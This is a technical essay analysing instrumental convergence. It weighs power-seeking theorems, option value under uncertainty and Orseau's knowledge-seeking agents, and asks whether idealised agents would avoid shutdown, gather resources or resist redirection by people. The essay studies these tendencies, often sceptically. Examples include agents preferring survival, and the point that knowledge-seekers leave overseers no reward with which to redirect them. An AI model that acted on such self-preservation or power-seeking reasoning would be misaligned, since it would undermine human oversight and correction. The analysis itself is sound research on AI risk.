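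The result supports the thesis of instrumental convergence less than it seems to. In the paper's example, every action except "down" kills the player. Most reward functions over *states* make it optimal to survive, and so to go down. But a learner that attaches rewards to its immediate *actions* still tends to choose one of the other four, and dies. Whether the learner tends to survive therefore depends on what its rewards attach to. A learner can be expected to seek options only if it can be redirected toward different long-run outcomes, which requires it to have learned how to reach them.

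An idealised planner that searches every course of action and maximises the reward of the screen shown at step 1,000 will leave the player's first room for most reward functions, because far more screens lie outside the room than inside. A real learning algorithm may never get out. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning system, explored too poorly to leave, and Turner and Tadepalli observe that no choice of rewards for keys, swords, torches and amulets could have changed that. An algorithm able to explore the next three rooms would find a sword there. If it stayed in the first room because keys were worth more than swords, swapping the two rewards would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli think Go-Explore, which records how to return to places it has found, is probably even more retargetable.

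On this account, an agent is less likely to seek options until it has explored well enough to discover them. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so will tend to seek power once they are capable enough. They label this speculation. The conjecture assumes, among other things, that training on different rewards gives agents correspondingly different goals.

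Competence at planning does not guarantee the condition either. The earlier agent that is 90 per cent sure which of two doors leads to shutdown, and is wrong, plans well, but measured by actual outcomes it is retargetable towards shutdown. Establishing the tendency for a Bayesian learner therefore requires taking its beliefs into account. Turner and Tadepalli offer a way to do this in an appendix, where they prove that any rule depending only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries is retargetable towards a set containing several copies of another, provided the swaps that produce the copies leave the whole menu of lotteries unchanged. Over a limited number of steps, visits to places, averaged over the prior, form a menu of lotteries, so the theorem also covers learners that are not Bayes-optimal. But whether this menu has the required symmetry again depends on the prior.

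Turner and Tadepalli say they do not see how to apply their main theorem to partially observable processes with infinitely many states. A BAMDP is generally such a process, and its hidden part is the identity of the true MDP. They also expect, but have not proved, that a procedure which converges to one with the tendency will show it after a finite time. That would cover algorithms that approach the optimal policy as they train, but not every Bayes-optimal learner, because some never approach that policy. For example, a caterpillar with a discount rate of 0.8 stays on its weed for life, however rich the bush may be.

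## The case that uncertainty makes open options more valuable

Whatever its goal, an agent that expects to learn has a reason to avoid choices it cannot undo, because it cannot revise them in light of what it learns later. On this view, the power-seeking theorems understate how strongly agents will keep their options open, because the theorems assume agents with nothing left to learn.

Economists worked out the argument while studying land development. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will be too ready to develop land that can never be restored.

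### The value of waiting to find out

Suppose a planner can clear an old forest for farming now, or leave it standing and decide again in the next period. Cleared land yields 6 in each of two periods and never becomes forest again. The standing forest yields 4 in the first period. In the second, it yields 12 if a plant that grows there turns out to have a medical use, which has probability 0.4, and nothing otherwise.

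Clearing now is worth 12. If the planner expects to learn nothing about the plant, the forest's average value in the second period is $0.4\times12=4.8$. That is less than the 6 from farming, so he would clear it then anyway, and waiting is worth only $4+6=10$. He clears now. But if laboratory results will arrive between the two periods, he can keep the forest when the plant is useful and clear it when it isn't. Waiting is then worth

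$$4+0.4\times12+0.6\times6=12.4,$$

and he leaves the forest alone. He needs no dislike of risk to reach this decision, since he simply adds up expected payoffs, as the agents in an MDP do.

The prospect of learning the results raises the value of waiting from 10 to 12.4. The difference of 2.4 is the quasi-option value of preserving the forest. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

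The quasi-option value of 2.4 is easy to confuse with two other quantities. Traeger (2014) describes quasi-option value as the value of learning on condition that one preserves, and distinguishes it from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use in investment theory, which is the net value of preserving when one will learn. In the forest, that net value is $12.4-12=0.4$. The value of information in the overall decision is also 0.4, because a planner without the information would clear the forest and get 12. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that quasi-option value is distinct from this value of information but bounded by it. In this example the bound is a lower bound, and 2.4 is well above it. A large quasi-option value therefore means that learning greatly improves one of the agent's choices, but the agent may still gain little by learning, because that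 choice may remain the worse one.

### Better information favours flexible positions

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, generalised the idea beyond land. They define flexibility for sequences of decisions and relate its value to the amount of information the agent expects to receive. Their applications include holding money, which can be exchanged for almost anything later, and delaying irreversible investments.

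To see the relationship, suppose the laboratory is less reliable, and its test result for the plant is correct with the same probability whether or not the plant is useful.

| Accuracy of the verdict | Clear now | Wait for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 10 |
| 80% | 12 | 11.2 |
| 90% | 12 | 11.8 |
| 95% | 12 | 12.1 |
| 100% | 12 | 12.4 |

The planner waits only if the verdict is more than about 93 per cent reliable. A verdict that is 60 per cent reliable is worthless to him, because even if it were favourable, he would expect the forest to be worth no more than a farm.

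The value of clearing stays the same throughout, for a reason that applies beyond this example. Let $p$ be the planner's belief that the plant is useful. News will raise or lower $p$, but its average stays at 0.4 because a Bayesian's expected future belief equals his current one. In the second period the standing forest is worth the larger of $12p$ and 6. That value rises with $p$ above one half and stays at 6 below it, so the more widely the news spreads $p$, the higher the forest's average value. Cleared land is worth 6 whatever $p$ is, so news does not change its value. Sadowski and Krishna (2014) make a similar connection in the other direction in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, where they characterise a stronger preference for flexibility by a "dilation" of the agent's beliefs, which is this kind of spreading.

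The argument has a short proof when the commitment is all-or-nothing. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, considers an agent that either commits permanently now or stays free to choose later. If the agent would stay free when it expects poor information, it will also stay free when it expects better information, because better information cannot lower the value of staying free and does not affect the value of committing. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

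This is the strongest form of the case for option-seeking. It implies that an agent that would stay switched on when it expects to learn little would also stay on when it expects to learn more. The result holds separately for every goal and every prior, so it doesn't need the reshuffled rewards or matching sets of options that the power-seeking theorems rely on. People behave the same way, at least in the laboratory. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) varied how much information subjects expected to receive and found strong support for the effect.

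But the proof compares two agents that start out equally ignorant and expect to learn different amounts. It does not compare an ignorant agent with one that already knows the dynamics, so it cannot show by itself that uncertainty makes agents seek options more than Turner and colleagues' theorems predict.

### Not knowing what one will want

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps infers a person's uncertainty about what she will want from her choices. She chooses among sets of options and later picks one item from the chosen set. For example, someone booking a restaurant might prefer a place that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only fish or only steak. If she knew which dish she would want, the longer menu would be exactly as good as the short menu with that dish.

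Kreps assumes that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and lets the combined set be strictly better than either part. With a further condition on when extra items stop adding value, he proves that such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. She rates a menu $X$ by

$$V(X)=\sum_s p(s)\,\max_{x\in X}U_s(x),$$

where $s$ runs over the tastes she might turn out to have, $p(s)$ is the weight of each, and $U_s(x)$ is what item $x$ would be worth to her if she had taste $s$.

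POWER has the same form, with the set of visit distributions available from a state in place of the menu and reward functions in place of tastes. It averages the best achievable value over goals. Turner and colleagues take this average because an onlooker doesn't know what the agent wants, whereas in Kreps's model the agent itself doesn't know. An agent that will discover its goal later, and still be free to act on it, should go where POWER is highest, but an agent that already knows its goal has no reason to.

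The difference is large even in the eight-state example. Suppose patient agents with uniform random rewards choose between the shutdown state and the pair of states on the right. If they know their rewards, two in three go right. If they don't yet know them but will learn them before settling, all of them go right, because the better of the two states has an expected reward of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for shutdown. The same holds for an agent that knows what it wants but not what each state contains.

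Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend the model in two ways. Following a later suggestion by Kreps, they treat it as a model of unforeseen contingencies, so a person can value flexibility without being able to list what might go wrong. Such a preference might be useful to an agent whose hypotheses leave out the truth, but Bayesian planning doesn't automatically produce it. They also allow the agent to prefer commitment in some contingencies, as when a dieter chooses a restaurant with no desserts. An agent that expected someone to alter its goal could have a similar reason to close off options before its altered self could use them, so protecting its goal can conflict with keeping options open.

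### Choices that are a matter of degree

Most choices about resources are matters of degree. Epstein's main theorem covers an agent that chooses an amount $x_1$ now, then receives some information, then chooses $x_2$ from a range that $x_1$ may have narrowed. Let $J(x_1,p)$ be the best expected value the agent can still obtain after choosing $x_1$ if the information leads it to beliefs $p$. The effect of better information depends on how the marginal value $\partial J/\partial x_1$, evaluated at the $x_1$ that is optimal with the better information, varies with $p$. If this marginal value is convex in $p$, meaning that its average rises when the possible beliefs are more spread out, an agent that expects better information chooses an $x_1$ at least as large as it otherwise would. If it is concave, the agent chooses an $x_1$ no larger than it otherwise would. If it is neither, some sources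 of information raise $x_1$ and others lower it.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to leave unpaved. He can pave more later but cannot remove a highway. The marginal value of an extra acre of farmland is zero if he will later want to pave it anyway, and positive if he won't. That function is convex, so he paves less now when he expects to know more later. Only news that could change his mind about paving more has this effect. If two messages would both lead him to keep all his remaining farmland, his decision today doesn't depend on whether he will be able to tell them apart.

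The prospect of learning more can make a person save either more or less today, even though money she spends now is unavailable later. Epstein's saver lives for three periods and, before the second, learns something about how well an investment will pay in the third. Let $\alpha$ measure how quickly extra spending loses its value to her as she spends more (economists call it relative risk aversion). Better information makes her save more if $\alpha$ is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

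Suppose she weights the three periods equally, earns no interest in the first, and then has an investment that either quadruples her money or cuts it to a quarter, with equal probability. With $\alpha=1/2$, she saves 71.9 per cent of her wealth if she must invest without knowing the return, and 73.8 per cent if she will learn the return before investing. With $\alpha=2$, she saves 71.1 per cent without the information and 70.3 per cent with it. Learning the return gives her more use for flexibility, but it also improves her future, so she needs to save less for later.

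The changes are small, but they matter for instrumental convergence because they concern resources, one of the standard examples of a convergent means. The irreversibility effect gives an agent a reason to avoid states it can't leave, but no general reason to hoard, because whether an agent that expects to learn keeps more in reserve depends on the shape of its goal. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, and always holds if the value of information rises with the degree of flexibility. It also finds that the effect fails if people are unwilling enough to shift benefits between periods, as Epstein's saver is when $\alpha$ is high.

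A further assumption is that the information arrives whatever the agent does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and point out that Arrow and Fisher introduced their concept in that setting. The forest planner gets his laboratory results by waiting, but other agents may have to act to learn. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear if the agent can get the information only by making an irreversible commitment, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

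A variant of the forest example shows how. A planner has two forests for two periods, each paying 5 a period while it stands. Cleared land pays 10 a period if the soil is good, which has probability 0.45, and nothing if it is bad. The soil is the same under both forests. If the planner can't learn about the soil, he leaves both forests standing for a total of 20, because cleared land averages only 4.5 a period. Now suppose clearing one forest reveals the soil quality before he decides about the other in the second period. The cleared land brings in an average of 9 over the two periods. The other forest pays 5 in the first period, and its land brings in an average of $0.45\times10+0.55\times5=7.25$ in the second. The expected total is 21.25, so he clears a forest he would have kept if he couldn't learn from clearing it. An agent exploring an unfamiliar world can be in the same position, and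 some of its experiments may lead into traps.

### A fork with unreliable doors

The following fork is a small example of how these effects change the number of goals that favour keeping options open. The figures are a new calculation, not a published result.

Going left leads to a single place, where the agent stays forever. Going right leads to two doors, each with its own place behind it. Each door independently works with probability 0.7 and otherwise opens onto a place worth 0. The agent knows what every place is worth to it, and these values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. There is no discounting, so only the place where the agent ends up counts.

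The value of the left-hand place is uniform between 0 and 1, so it falls below any number $v$ in that range for a share $v$ of goals. The share of goals that favour right therefore equals the average value of going right. The better of the two places behind the doors has value $a$, which averages 2/3, and the worse has value $b$, which averages 1/3.

| What the agent faces on the right | Value of going right | Goals that favour right |
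|---|---|---|
| Both doors known to work | $a$ | 66.7% |
| Must commit to a door untested | $0.7a$ | 46.7% |
| Can test a door first | $0.7a+0.3\times0.7b$ | 53.7% |
| Must commit; a broken door opens on a place of random value $c$ | $0.7a+0.3c$ | 61.7% |

The fall from 66.7 to 46.7 per cent reverses the prediction, because the single certain place is now the better choice for most goals than the pair of uncertain ones. An agent that knew each door had a fixed 30 per cent chance of jamming would make the same choices, so ignorance itself does not cause the fall. When an agent cannot learn about the dynamics soon enough to act on what it learns, its uncertainty has the same effect as ordinary risk, and here the side with more options carries that risk.

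Letting the agent test a door restores the majority of goals favouring right. The agent tests the door to the better place and, if that door is broken, tries the other. Some goals that favoured left now favour right, and none switches the other way, as Epstein's proof implies. Testing the second door too would add nothing, since the agent has no better option if both are broken. For most goals to favour right, each door must work with probability above 0.75 without a test, but only above about 0.63 with one.

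The 53.7 per cent is still well below the 66.7 per cent for doors known to work. It also equals the average share for an agent that already knows which doors work when it reaches the fork. That agent faces two working doors 49 per cent of the time, one 42 per cent of the time and none the other 9 per cent, so its average share is $0.49\times2/3+0.42\times1/2=0.537$. It does better than the agent that tests, because it never goes right when both doors are broken. Expecting to learn therefore makes the testing agent more inclined to seek options than an equally ignorant agent that can't learn, but on average no more inclined than an agent that already knows.

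In the last row, both broken doors lead to the same fourth place, whose value is random like the others, and the committing agent favours right for 61.7 per cent of goals. So 15 of the 20 percentage points lost in the second row come from assuming that failure is as bad as possible for every goal, and only 5 from the agent having less control over where it ends up. If the agent can also test a door in this version, the share rises to 65.2 per cent. The prediction therefore holds up fairly well when actions go astray at random, but much less well when they may destroy the agent or leave it with nothing.

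These percentages also depend on drawing the values uniformly. Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" was designed to avoid that kind of dependence. Suppose the four places in the last version are worth 1, 0.95, 0.75 and 0, in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these values, which together form an orbit, and the committing agent goes left in 14 of them. So although right is better for most uniformly drawn goals, it is not optimal for "most reward functions" in the sense of the theorems, because left is better for most of this orbit. If the agent can test one door, it goes left in 12 of the assignments and right in the other 12.

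Adding doors helps an agent that can test them much more than one that must choose without testing. Suppose there are ten doors, each of which still works with probability 0.7 and is worth 0 otherwise. If all the doors were known to work, right would be best for 90.9 per cent of goals. An agent that must choose without testing favours right for 63.6 per cent of goals, while an agent that can test as many doors as it likes favours right for 87.0 per cent. When there are many alternatives and trying one does not close off the rest, learning recovers nearly all of the original tendency to favour right.

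Adding Kreps's kind of uncertainty makes all the agents choose the same way. Suppose the agent at the two-door fork doesn't know what any place is worth to it, and will find out after going right but before choosing a door. Going left is worth 1/2 on average. If the doors are reliable, or if the agent can test one, going right is worth more, so every such agent goes right. But if it must commit to an untested door, going right is worth only 0.467, so every such agent goes left. An agent's uncertainty about its own rewards therefore strengthens whichever tendency the dynamics create, even if that is a tendency to give up options.

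### Empowerment in Self-AIXI

In the arguments so far, options are valuable only for the reward they bring. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) go further in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claiming that an idealised learner also seeks control intrinsically, as part of its drive to reduce uncertainty. They base this claim on Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a learning-based approximation to AIXI. AIXI searches every possible sequence of future actions, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour from its past actions and chooses the action that looks best given that prediction.

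The prediction is a weighted mixture of policies, written $\zeta$. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to the agent's objective that depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\zeta)$, which measures how far $\zeta$ is from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and is zero if the two assign the same probabilities to every action. A weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term, and $\lambda=0$ gives the original Self-AIXI.

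They then reinterpret this term as part of variational empowerment. Empowerment, the older measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next, is usually too hard to compute, so researchers replace part of the calculation with a learned approximation. In Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation, averaged over histories and added up over the steps ahead,

$$\text{variational empowerment}=\text{empowerment}-\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i).$$

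As Self-AIXI learns, the divergence shrinks and variational empowerment rises. They conclude that universal agents maximise empowerment, and that power-seeking can therefore be intrinsic as well as instrumental. In their example, an agent chooses between a region where it has many possible actions and one where it has few. If both give the same short-term reward, they say, an agent that seeks only external reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment prefers the region where it has more control.

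The equation doesn't support that conclusion. Learning shrinks the divergence but need not raise the empowerment term, which measures control. Consider an agent whose goal makes shutdown optimal. At first it predicts shutdown with probability 0.5, so the divergence is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Once it predicts its own choice with probability 0.99, the divergence is 0.01. Its variational empowerment has risen by 0.68 because it now correctly predicts that it will switch itself off. An agent can therefore maximise the measure in this sense by making the approximation accurate, without moving anywhere with more options.

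The example of the two regions doesn't establish an intrinsic motive either. A Bayes-optimal agent already counts the later reward that control and information would bring, so it may prefer one region even when their short-term rewards are equal. If control would bring no later reward, the agent is indifferent unless its designers add a bonus for control.

Hayashi and Takahashi present no experiments. They assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that computation is unlimited and that the agent can approximate empowerment. The added term is absent from the original Self-AIXI and, by their convergence result, goes to zero as the agent learns. It could at most affect behaviour early on, and the direction of that effect is unclear. $\lambda$ is positive in the main text but negative in a passage in the appendix. Read literally, their formula with a positive $\lambda$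 lowers the score of any action that is more probable under the optimal policy than under the agent's self-prediction, which would push the agent away from the optimal policy.

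## The case that uncertain agents seek knowledge

At the fork with two unreliable doors, once an agent finds that the door to its preferred place works, it has no reason to test the other. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would test both. Each test would give it about 0.88 bits of information, compared with one bit from learning the result of a fair coin flip.

Most of the theory behind the view that uncertain agents seek knowledge concerns agents built to value knowledge as an end. Agents with other goals value it as a means, and they explore only while doing so serves those goals. For example, the caterpillar with a discount rate of 0.8 never tastes the bush. A caterpillar that valued only information would go to the bush at any discount rate above zero, because one bite is worth 0.47 bits and it would learn nothing from the weed.

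AIXI also values knowledge only as a means to reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that because AIXI weighs exploration against reward in a Bayesian way, it explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior.

Some designers add a bonus for information to the reward, which makes knowledge look like an end when it is still a means. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) analyses such a bonus in active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which agents choose actions partly for what they will reveal. Its main result is a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Adding the value of information to a naive agent's reward closes the gap between that agent and the Bayes-optimal one. For example, a bonus of 5 for the first bite would be enough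 to make the certainty-equivalent caterpillar taste the bush instead of leaving. The bonus corrects a flaw in the caterpillar's planning without changing its goal, which is still food.

So most goals give an agent some reason to learn, but which facts it has reason to learn, and when it has reason to stop, depend on the goal. A stronger prediction is possible only if learning is itself the agent's goal.

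### Agents that value only what they learn

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent that has no reward to maximise and instead tries to explore its world completely and optimally. Orseau placed it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff's method of prediction, which uses the universal prior but takes no actions. In a later version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, Orseau (2014) motivated the design by pointing out that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because a teacher has to supply the rewards that define its tasks.

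The agent plans as AIXI does, with a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments, and only its utility differs. Let $h$ be its history, $\pi$ a plan, and $x$ a possible sequence of observations from now to the end of its horizon. The entropy-seeking agent chooses the plan with the highest

$$V_H^{\pi}(h)=-\sum_{x}\xi^{\pi}(x\mid h)\,\log_2\xi^{\pi}(x\mid h).$$

This is the Shannon entropy, in bits, of what the agent expects to observe. It is high if many sequences are about equally likely, and zero if the agent knows what it will see. Orseau also defined a variant that uses the probability instead of its logarithm. Both variants favour observations the agent thinks improbable.

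Two years later, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, defined an information-seeking agent for worlds that contain chance. It maximises

$$V_I^{\pi}(h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\sum_{x}\nu^{\pi}(x\mid h)\,\log_2\frac{\nu^{\pi}(x\mid h)}{\xi^{\pi}(x\mid h)}.$$

The fraction compares how well one environment $\nu$ predicts the observations with how well the mixture does. If all the hypotheses make the same predictions, every fraction is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the plan has no value. The formula equals the reduction the agent expects in its uncertainty about the environment, measured by the entropy of its posterior weights.

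The two utilities are related by

$$V_H^{\pi}(h)=V_I^{\pi}(h)+\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,H(\nu^{\pi}),$$

where $H(\nu^\pi)$ is the entropy the observations would still have if the agent knew that $\nu$ was the true environment. That last term is noise. In a class of deterministic environments it is zero, and the two agents behave identically.

### The lever and the coin

At each step, the agent can either pull the earlier lever or flip a fair coin. The lever opens a gate with probability 0.9 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B, and the two environments are equally likely.

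| Seen so far | Lever: entropy | Lever: information | Coin: entropy | Coin: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The gate opened once | 0.68 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The gate opened twice | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0 |

At the start, the entropy-seeking agent is indifferent between the lever and the coin, since it expects each to surprise it equally. After one pull of the lever, it can partly predict the next result, so the entropy of that result drops to 0.68 bits and the agent prefers the coin. It therefore pulls the lever at most once and otherwise always flips the coin. If it does pull the lever, there is a one in ten chance that the result misleads it and leaves it permanently 90 per cent sure of the wrong environment.

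The information-seeking agent never flips the coin. Both environments give heads a probability of 1/2, so a flip cannot change its beliefs. A pull of the lever can leave it less certain than before. If the gate opens once and then fails to open, the agent is back at even odds and has lost 0.53 bits. But before the second pull, its expected gain from pulling is 0.21 bits, compared with zero from a flip.

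In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged the flaw in the earlier design. He said that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever.

The information-seeking agent avoids this only if its hypotheses represent noise as noise. Suppose we replace the hypothesis "this is a fair coin" with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, one for each possible sequence of the next ten flips. The agent's predictions stay the same, but each flip now eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses and counts as a full bit of knowledge, so the agent prefers the coin to the lever. An information-seeker that used only the deterministic programs in Hutter's formula for AIXI would always have this problem. The agent of Orseau and colleagues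 has all computable stochastic environments among its hypotheses, including one in which the coin is fair.

What an agent counts as knowledge thus depends on how its designers divide the possibilities into hypotheses, even for ordinary facts. If an agent has a single hypothesis in which someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals one face down, turning the card over is worth nothing to the agent, even if other people care which card it is.

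### An action that teaches nothing

Removing chance from the observations does not entirely fix the entropy-seeking agent. Leike and Hutter give an example with two environments, each with weight 1/2, and an agent that cares only about its next observation. If it takes action $\alpha$, the first environment shows a 0 with probability 0.1 and the second shows a 1 with probability 0.1. Otherwise the environment ends and the agent observes nothing. If it takes action $\beta$, both environments show a 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise end.

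Only $\alpha$ can tell the agent which environment it is in. Its mixture gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.05 each after $\alpha$, and the entropy formula gives

$$-2\times0.05\,\log_2 0.05\approx0.432.$$

After $\beta$ the mixture gives 0 a probability of 0.5, so the formula gives $-0.5\log_2 0.5=0.5$. The agent therefore chooses $\beta$, which teaches it nothing. The probabilities of the observations add up to less than 1 because the environment may end. The formula has no term for that event, but it counts the resulting lower probability of 0 as information to be gained.

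As in the example, the universal mixture's probabilities do not add up to 1, because some programs stop producing output. The solution is to rescale the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. In the example, the value of $\alpha$ then becomes 1 bit and that of $\beta$ becomes 0, and the agent makes the informative choice.

The rescaling also affects self-preservation. Action $\alpha$ ends the environment with probability 0.9, and $\beta$ with probability 0.5. After rescaling, these probabilities no longer influence the agent's choice, because it plans as if the environment were certain to continue. An entropy-seeking agent that plans this way would accept almost any risk of ending the environment in return for a slightly more informative observation.

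### What the convergence theorems guarantee

A Bayesian agent with the universal prior learns to predict the results of whatever policy it follows. It generally does not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it can settle into a poor policy and never discover a better one. Theorists designed knowledge-seeking agents partly to fix this problem.

Orseau proved in 2011 that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which set how far ahead it plans at each time. Leike and Hutter report that the result holds for both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Strong asymptotic optimality means that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy approaches the best possible value. "Value" here means knowledge gained, so the theorem does not imply that the agent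 will be good at collecting rewards.

Orseau and colleagues show that, in stochastic environments, the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Their agent works for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, and for any prior over that class, but it needs unlimited computing power. Leike and Hutter prove that, for finite horizons, policies within any small margin of the best are limit-computable, which is also true of AIXI.

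These theorems describe what an agent can still learn in its current situation, because they define the best possible value as the best value given the agent's actual history. So an agent that has gone through one of two doors and cannot return may satisfy the theorems without ever learning what was behind the other.

Reward-seeking agents can also have guarantees of this sort. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds bursts of information-seeking to a reward-maximiser. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a reward-seeking agent whose value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in all computable stochastic environments, as long as its horizon is bounded. Thorough exploration can therefore serve reward, but Bayes-optimal planning alone does not produce it, so a designer who wants long-run optimality has to build that exploration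 in.

### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

Orseau and colleagues included toy experiments with their theorems in 2013. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared several of the idealised agents in small mazes, using rough approximations that could run on an ordinary computer. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they show the difference between entropy and information in working programs.

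The standard maze was a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, some of them walls. An agent could move in four directions or stand still, and it sensed only whether each neighbouring tile was a wall. It lost 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile, which looked like any empty tile, held a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. An agent chose each action by simulating 600 possible futures, looking six steps ahead. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs and scored the knowledge-seekers by the share of the maze they explored.

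They gave the agents two kinds of beliefs. Under the narrow model, an agent knew the layout and was uncertain only about which tile held the dispenser, so it had 100 hypotheses. Under the broad model, it was uncertain about every tile separately, including whether it was a wall and how often any dispenser there would give a reward.

With the narrow model, an agent that found the dispenser had nothing left to learn. The entropy-seeking agents stayed there anyway, because the dispenser's unreliable rewards were the only thing they still couldn't predict. Each reward had a 75 per cent chance of arriving, which by my calculation gives 0.81 bits of entropy per step indefinitely. The information-seeking agent no longer valued any action over another, since all were worth nothing to it, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze.

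All the knowledge-seekers explored more with the broad model, and the information-seeker explored far more than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early but ignored it, and had seen over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. It was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, refining its estimates of how often they gave a reward. The reward-seeking agents, which were based on AIXI, had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150 with either model.

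Changing the model made a large difference even though the agent's utility and maze stayed the same. Predicting what a knowledge-seeker will do therefore requires knowing its hypotheses as well as its goal. The mazes contained no resources to gather, no off switch and nobody to interfere, so they provide no evidence on whether such an agent would seek power.

### Would a knowledge-seeker seek power?

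An agent that wants to learn as much as possible seems to need most of the things on Bostrom's list. It has to survive to observe anything, it can run more experiments with more resources, and it learns less if somebody restricts what it may try. This argument leaves open how much follows from the definitions.

The case for survival is the strongest. If shutdown produces the same blank observations under every hypothesis, the information formula gives it a value of zero. The agent therefore prefers any informative action to shutdown, whatever its prior and however short its horizon. The power-seeking theorems, by contrast, hold only for most goals, and some goals favour shutdown. In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau similarly says that a trap in which every observation is the same has no value to a knowledge-seeker, even though the agent could predict everything in it perfectly. He also says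 that an agent in the standard framework can foresee an anvil destroying its sensors and cutting off all further information.

The proof depends on how the agent represents its own death. An agent that expects blank observations after the anvil falls has a reason to step aside. If it instead models death as the end of its observations and rescales its probabilities as in Leike and Hutter's solution, its calculations leave out the danger.

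A similar argument applies to freedom to experiment. If the agent can reproduce, after action $a$, every plan available after $a'$, with the same observations under each hypothesis, then it can learn at least as much after $a$, because it can choose from the same plans and possibly more. This is also proved, but it shows only that extra options do no harm. They help if they reveal something the agent could not otherwise find out.

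That condition separates knowledge-seeking from option-seeking. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a hall of a hundred familiar rooms, and the other leads to a single room with a lamp that is either red or blue. The agent can stay forever in any room it reaches. If each room has an independent uniform random reward and the lamp's colour affects none of them, the hall is the better choice under 99 per cent of goals for a patient agent that knows the rewards. A knowledge-seeking agent chooses the room with the lamp, gaining one bit of information but giving up nearly all its options.

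Resources raise the same issue. A telescope is valuable to a knowledge-seeker if the agent's hypotheses disagree about what it will show, while a warehouse full of gold may be worth nothing. In a world as varied as ours, an agent with broad hypotheses would probably find uses for energy, laboratories and computers, since these serve many kinds of experiment. But this is a judgement about the world and the agent's prior, and no theorem here establishes it. Concluding that the agent would take such resources from people or resist their attempts to stop it also requires assumptions about how people would respond and what the agent believes about them. The utility function itself provides little protection against harm, because it assigns a harmful experiment the same value as a harmless one that reveals as much.

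Orseau defends the design as protection against a different danger, that an agent seeking reward may learn to produce the reward signal for itself. Knowledge, he told Muehlhauser, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". The agent would already know anything it planted there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, though he was not completely sure. The argument assumes that the agent keeps its memory. Orseau mentions his work with Mark Ring, in which the environment can read and alter the agent's memory, and says that an agent would generally find such changes hard to detect. An agent that measured its learning against its current memory could forget a fact and then get credit for learning it again.

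Even if Orseau's argument is correct, it does not make the knowledge-seeking agent easier to control. The agent can't satisfy itself with a fake signal, so it has to keep investigating the real world, whereas an agent that can may need very little from outside. It also needs no teacher, so people have no reward they can use to redirect it.

The main reason to doubt that a knowledge-seeker would keep accumulating power is that information runs out. The mixture contains each hypothesis with its prior weight, so $\xi(x)$ is never smaller than $w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$, and the logarithm in the information formula can average at most $\log_2(1/w(\nu))$ under hypothesis $\nu$. Whatever the agent does and however long it lives, the information it can expect to gain is therefore at most

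$$\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)},$$

which is the entropy of its prior. For the narrow maze model with its 100 hypotheses, the limit is 6.6 bits. An agent that has collected them all is indifferent between every remaining action, including switching itself off. It has no reason to defend itself or to acquire anything more. No such limit applies in general to an agent that wants paperclips.

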